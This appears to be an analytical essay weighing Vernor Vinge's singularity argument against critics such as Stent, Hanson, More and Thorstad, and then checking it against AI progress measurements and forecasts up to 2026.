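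Vinge relied mainly on what can be called the intelligence argument:

1. Technology can produce superhuman intelligence.
2. The fields it depends on, above all computing, will keep improving until somebody builds it.
3. Once it exists, it will take over progress from human beings.

None of these premises is about technology as a whole. When Vinge restated his position on 16 September 1998, his only condition was that technical progress continue "for another few years". He noted that some routes to a singularity, such as biotechnology, might be only indirectly connected with Moore's law.

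Vinge's 1998 restatement was also more modest than his 1993 essay, in which he expected progress to become much faster. He now claimed only that people would find progress harder to understand. Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing and speed. The complaint was fair, because superhuman minds could do things that people can't understand even if technology improved no faster than before.

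Even a slowdown in computing need not stop superhuman intelligence. Suppose it requires computers a thousand times as powerful as today's, which is about ten doublings, and the first doubling takes two years:

| Time each doubling takes | Time for all ten |
|---|---|
| Always two years | 20 years |
| 10% longer than the one before | 32 years |
| 25% longer than the one before | 67 years |
| 50% longer than the one before | 227 years |

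A slowdown only postpones a singularity, though a severe one postpones it for centuries. A slowdown in some other field, such as spaceflight, may not matter at all. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk about futures without superhuman intelligence, Vinge complained about the lack of progress in spaceflight, much as Zubrin had. Launching a kilogram into orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had around 1980. Vinge nevertheless called a singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe.

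### Vinge's answer to Stent

Stent expected progress to end within decades, but Vinge pointed out that Stent himself had made an exception for transhuman intelligence.

Vinge brought up Stent while describing the world he expected if the singularity failed to happen, not to refute him. As a refutation, Vinge's argument would beg the question, because it assumes that progress will last long enough for someone to build a superhuman mind. The two men disagreed about whether it would, but agreed about what would follow in either case.

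Vinge and Stent each had some independent evidence. Vinge could point to the steady improvement in hardware. Stent suspected that a brain might be unable to explain itself, which would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to understand a mind before they could build one.

The AI systems of the 2020s have weakened Stent's case. Their developers train a network on enormous amounts of data, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, without having to write down how to think. Nobody can fully explain how the resulting network works, but it can write programs and prove theorems. This doesn't show that the same method can produce a mind better than human minds in every respect, but the lack of a theory of the brain has been less of an obstacle than Stent thought.

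### If software cannot keep up with hardware

Believers in stagnation can reply that computing might slow down too. Vinge took this possibility seriously, and in September 1998 he ranked a failure to manage complex software ahead of a singularity through enhanced human minds or through "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are growing into a single superorganism.

In his reply to Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, Vinge invented a law for this scenario and called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The best that software can do, *E*, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, *H*:

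*E* = *k* log *H*

If *H* doubles every two years, log *H* rises by the same fixed amount every two years. Exponential progress in hardware then produces only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that this law was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

In his 2007 talk he described how bad software could eventually stop hardware as well:

1. Projects that try to use the growing power of computers fail more and more spectacularly.
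2. Customers lose interest in better hardware because nobody can use it properly.
3. Manufacturers slow down their improvements, so Moore's law fails even though physics would allow it to continue.
4. Research on materials stagnates, partly because it no longer gets new generations of computers.
5. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do technologies that depend on it, such as machines that assemble things molecule by molecule.

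Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wandering around and asking where the singularity was. The scenario gives the stagnation argument a way for failure in one field to spread to the fields around it, which Zubrin's comparison lacked.

A singularity hasn't happened so far. In 1998 Vinge suggested watching how programmers built large systems. He would bet on failure if they went on treating the work as engineering, with deterministic methods, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological ones. In that case, the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals in ten or fifteen years. Neural networks fit this second description quite well. They won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, fourteen years after he wrote, and AI companies have since bought all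 the chips they could get.

Vinge also thought that attempts to stop this research would fail, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage. A country that banned it would only ensure that someone else made the advances first. This is a good reason to expect some research to continue despite a ban, but a ban could still slow it. Nuclear power has economic and military uses too, and by Zubrin's account political controversy delayed it for decades.

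### When each improvement is harder than the last

In a 1998 comment, Hanson suggested that some people pictured an engineer who keeps redesigning himself to be 1 per cent smarter and finds the task equally hard every time.

Suppose the first improvement takes a year. Each later one then takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before. The engineer doubles his intelligence in about 50 years and doubles it again in another 25, and he could make infinitely many improvements within 101 years. But if every improvement is also 1 per cent harder than the last, the added difficulty offsets his added intelligence, and he improves by 1 per cent a year forever. If the difficulty rises faster than that, he slows down.

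Hanson expected the task to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet extra schooling eventually adds less and less to their productivity. Average IQ scores had risen greatly during the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but their design tasks had also become harder, so Moore's law had not sped up.

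He also distinguished higher output from faster growth. A faster computer makes certain calculations cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't make the economy grow faster from then on.

These examples are evidence against an automatic explosion. They are weaker evidence about machines that could do research by themselves, since human engineers still did the designing in every case. Later the same month, Hanson himself modelled a much larger effect when he let machines replace workers instead of only helping them.

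### Delays outside the computer

More was sure that machines would someday reach human intelligence, but he doubted that they would then quickly surpass it, or that the world would change overnight if they did.

Human-level minds already exist, More argued, and human scientists have not used theirs to create anything smarter. A machine might think faster than a person, but a large community of people can also do a lot of thinking by dividing up the work. He borrowed an example from Vinge, who had doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. More believed a very fast human mind might be similarly limited, still short of imagination and unable to handle long chains of reasoning.

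The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives two replies. A machine may represent the world better, which would make it superior in quality as well as speed. Engineers might also copy a human brain into a computer, and would then not be starting from a dog. The second reply works only up to a point. In his September 1998 message, Vinge granted that people who only ran faster would not become much greater within themselves, although outsiders would see them as superhuman in a way.

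More also thought the physical world would hold a fast mind back, because the mind would have to wait for experimental results, raise money, and persuade slower people and companies to cooperate. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Such delays can turn a runaway into ordinary exponential growth. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor twice as capable, and the first round takes 12 months. If every round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years. Now suppose that 3 of the first 12 months are spent on building and testing, which greater intelligence can't shorten. The first ten rounds then take four years, and every later round takes just over three months, which is still astonishingly fast. If each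 round needs a new chip factory that takes three years to build, capability doubles about every three years at best.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this round-trip time a neglected part of the problem. It also highlights growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date. An economy whose growth rate rose by one percentage point every year would grow this way.

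Vinge thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they left behind. He also expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that owners would scrap even huge investments in the old ones. But as More argued, the superhuman minds would first have to build the infrastructure and technologies at the pace of the existing world.

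### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad turned objections like these into a general argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

He points out that this requires a great deal of growth. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates assume faster growth. In one model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

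Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast.
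- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips were only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He also warns against extrapolating from a curve. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. In 2026 the population is a little over 8 billion.

For the last of his five reasons, Thorstad notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent. Under Vinge's joke law, software would have become only about three times as effective, which seems much closer to the truth. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

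Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess programs receive Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each decade. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* makes the same point about measures of progress. Thorstad is right that believers in an explosion should say which scale they mean, but his evidence also depends on the choice of scale.

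Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing can't show what happens after the easy discoveries are gone. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

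Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

Rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort each further gain takes. If both double, intelligence grows no faster than before. The design effort that kept computers doubling in capacity every 18 months rose enormously, so the history of chips is evidence of growing recalcitrance. Bostrom thought that effort had been roughly constant, according to Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum.

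### Replies to Thorstad

In the comments on that summary, one reader objected that standard growth models can include strongly diminishing returns and still predict runaway growth, provided that machines do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more machines. Another replied that the paper had presented diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and had said that a strong argument was needed to outweigh them.

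This defence is fair but incomplete. The answer depends on whether research effort rises faster than ideas get harder to find. For AI research, some economists' estimates imply that it does and others that it doesn't.

Other readers argued that bottlenecks can be overcome. A company short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that need less, and bottlenecks had not kept machines from becoming superhuman at chess. But a chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately, while somebody testing a drug has to wait to see how patients respond. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the possible futures as a contest between bottlenecks and innovations, with stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster and a singularity if innovations do. Nobody can yet count either one, so this comparison also lacks a unit of progress.

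Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answered Thorstad at length in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is far easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

As part of their case, they count copies of an AI researcher as extra researchers. A reader objected that identical copies, unlike newly hired people, bring no new ideas, training or background. The reply was that copies of Ava, an imaginary talented engineer at a leading laboratory, could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must eventually hire less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but said that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots. Both effects are real, and which matters more probably depends on how many copies there are.

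*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also takes a middle position, in which the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but a short period of self-improvement large enough to affect safety is credible.

Thorstad's conclusion is stronger against Bostrom's model than against Vinge's 1998 restatement, because the restatement doesn't mention sustained growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is also a stronger objection to Bostrom's model than to Vinge's restatement. Such a curve might flatten out just above human ability or a thousand times higher, and we can't tell which from its shape alone.

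### The evidence from AI in 2026

Twenty-eight years have passed since Vinge wrote of a "few years", and computing has kept improving throughout. Growth in the world economy and in productivity has been unremarkable over the same period. If these figures reflect a slowdown in general progress, it did not prevent fast progress in computing, the field Vinge cared about most.

The clearest measurements come from METR. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, which is a doubling about every five months. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable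 because it has too few long tasks.

A system that fails half the time is also far from being a dependable colleague. METR mostly uses software and research tasks that it can score clearly, and much of a scientist's work can't be scored so clearly.

The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But in a September 2026 update, Epoch reported a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress on this index accelerated once and then became steady, while progress on METR's scale has been exponential.

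A model's results can also depend on the software around it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. No leading model had reached 1 per cent in March, so even the lower score is a large advance.

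These are all advances in AI, but a singularity would also require AI to speed up further progress. The best place to look for that is inside the companies that make AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system could work under human direction to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

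Even if AI did 26 per cent of a company's research instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the research as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster unless the researchers used the time saved to do more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a greater role for AI in research does not prove there is a sustained process in which each improvement helps produce the next.

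Outside tests have had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

In Epoch's data, the best AI models improved by about the same number of points each year between 2024 and 2026, even though AI was helping the companies that built them far more by the end of that period. The help may be too recent to show in the results, or the work may have become harder as fast as the researchers became more productive, which is how Hanson explained Moore's law in 1998.

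AI can also outpace a slowly growing economy for only a limited time. Suppose AI takes 1 per cent of world output, and spending on it triples every year while the economy hardly grows. AI would take all of world output in a little over four years. Companies can postpone this because computing gets cheaper, but not indefinitely. General stagnation could therefore eventually slow AI, unless AI first makes the rest of the economy grow faster.

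### Vinge's dates

Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month, but it was not superhuman in his sense. He was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, and as of October 2026 his outer limit of 2030 is about four years away.

Vinge's 1993 essay helps to explain the wait. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the power of the brain in ten to forty years. Moravec estimated that power at about ten trillion operations a second, which the largest supercomputers reached soon after 2000. Vinge had warned that the software would probably involve many false starts, in which case thinking machines would appear only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. This is roughly what happened with the AI of the 2020s.

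His 2007 definition requires the new creatures to surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. No existing system does, although some are better than nearly everyone at particular kinds of mathematics and programming. In July 2026, the typical forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, and that system would not necessarily be superhuman. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median of 2050 for a demanding form of general AI, assuming it arrives this century.

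Vinge, who died in March 2024, will have been off by a few years if the Metaculus forecast is right, which would be impressive for a prediction made almost four decades ahead, but too early by twenty years or more if the experts are right. His argument about intelligence could still be correct in either case, because it doesn't include a deadline.
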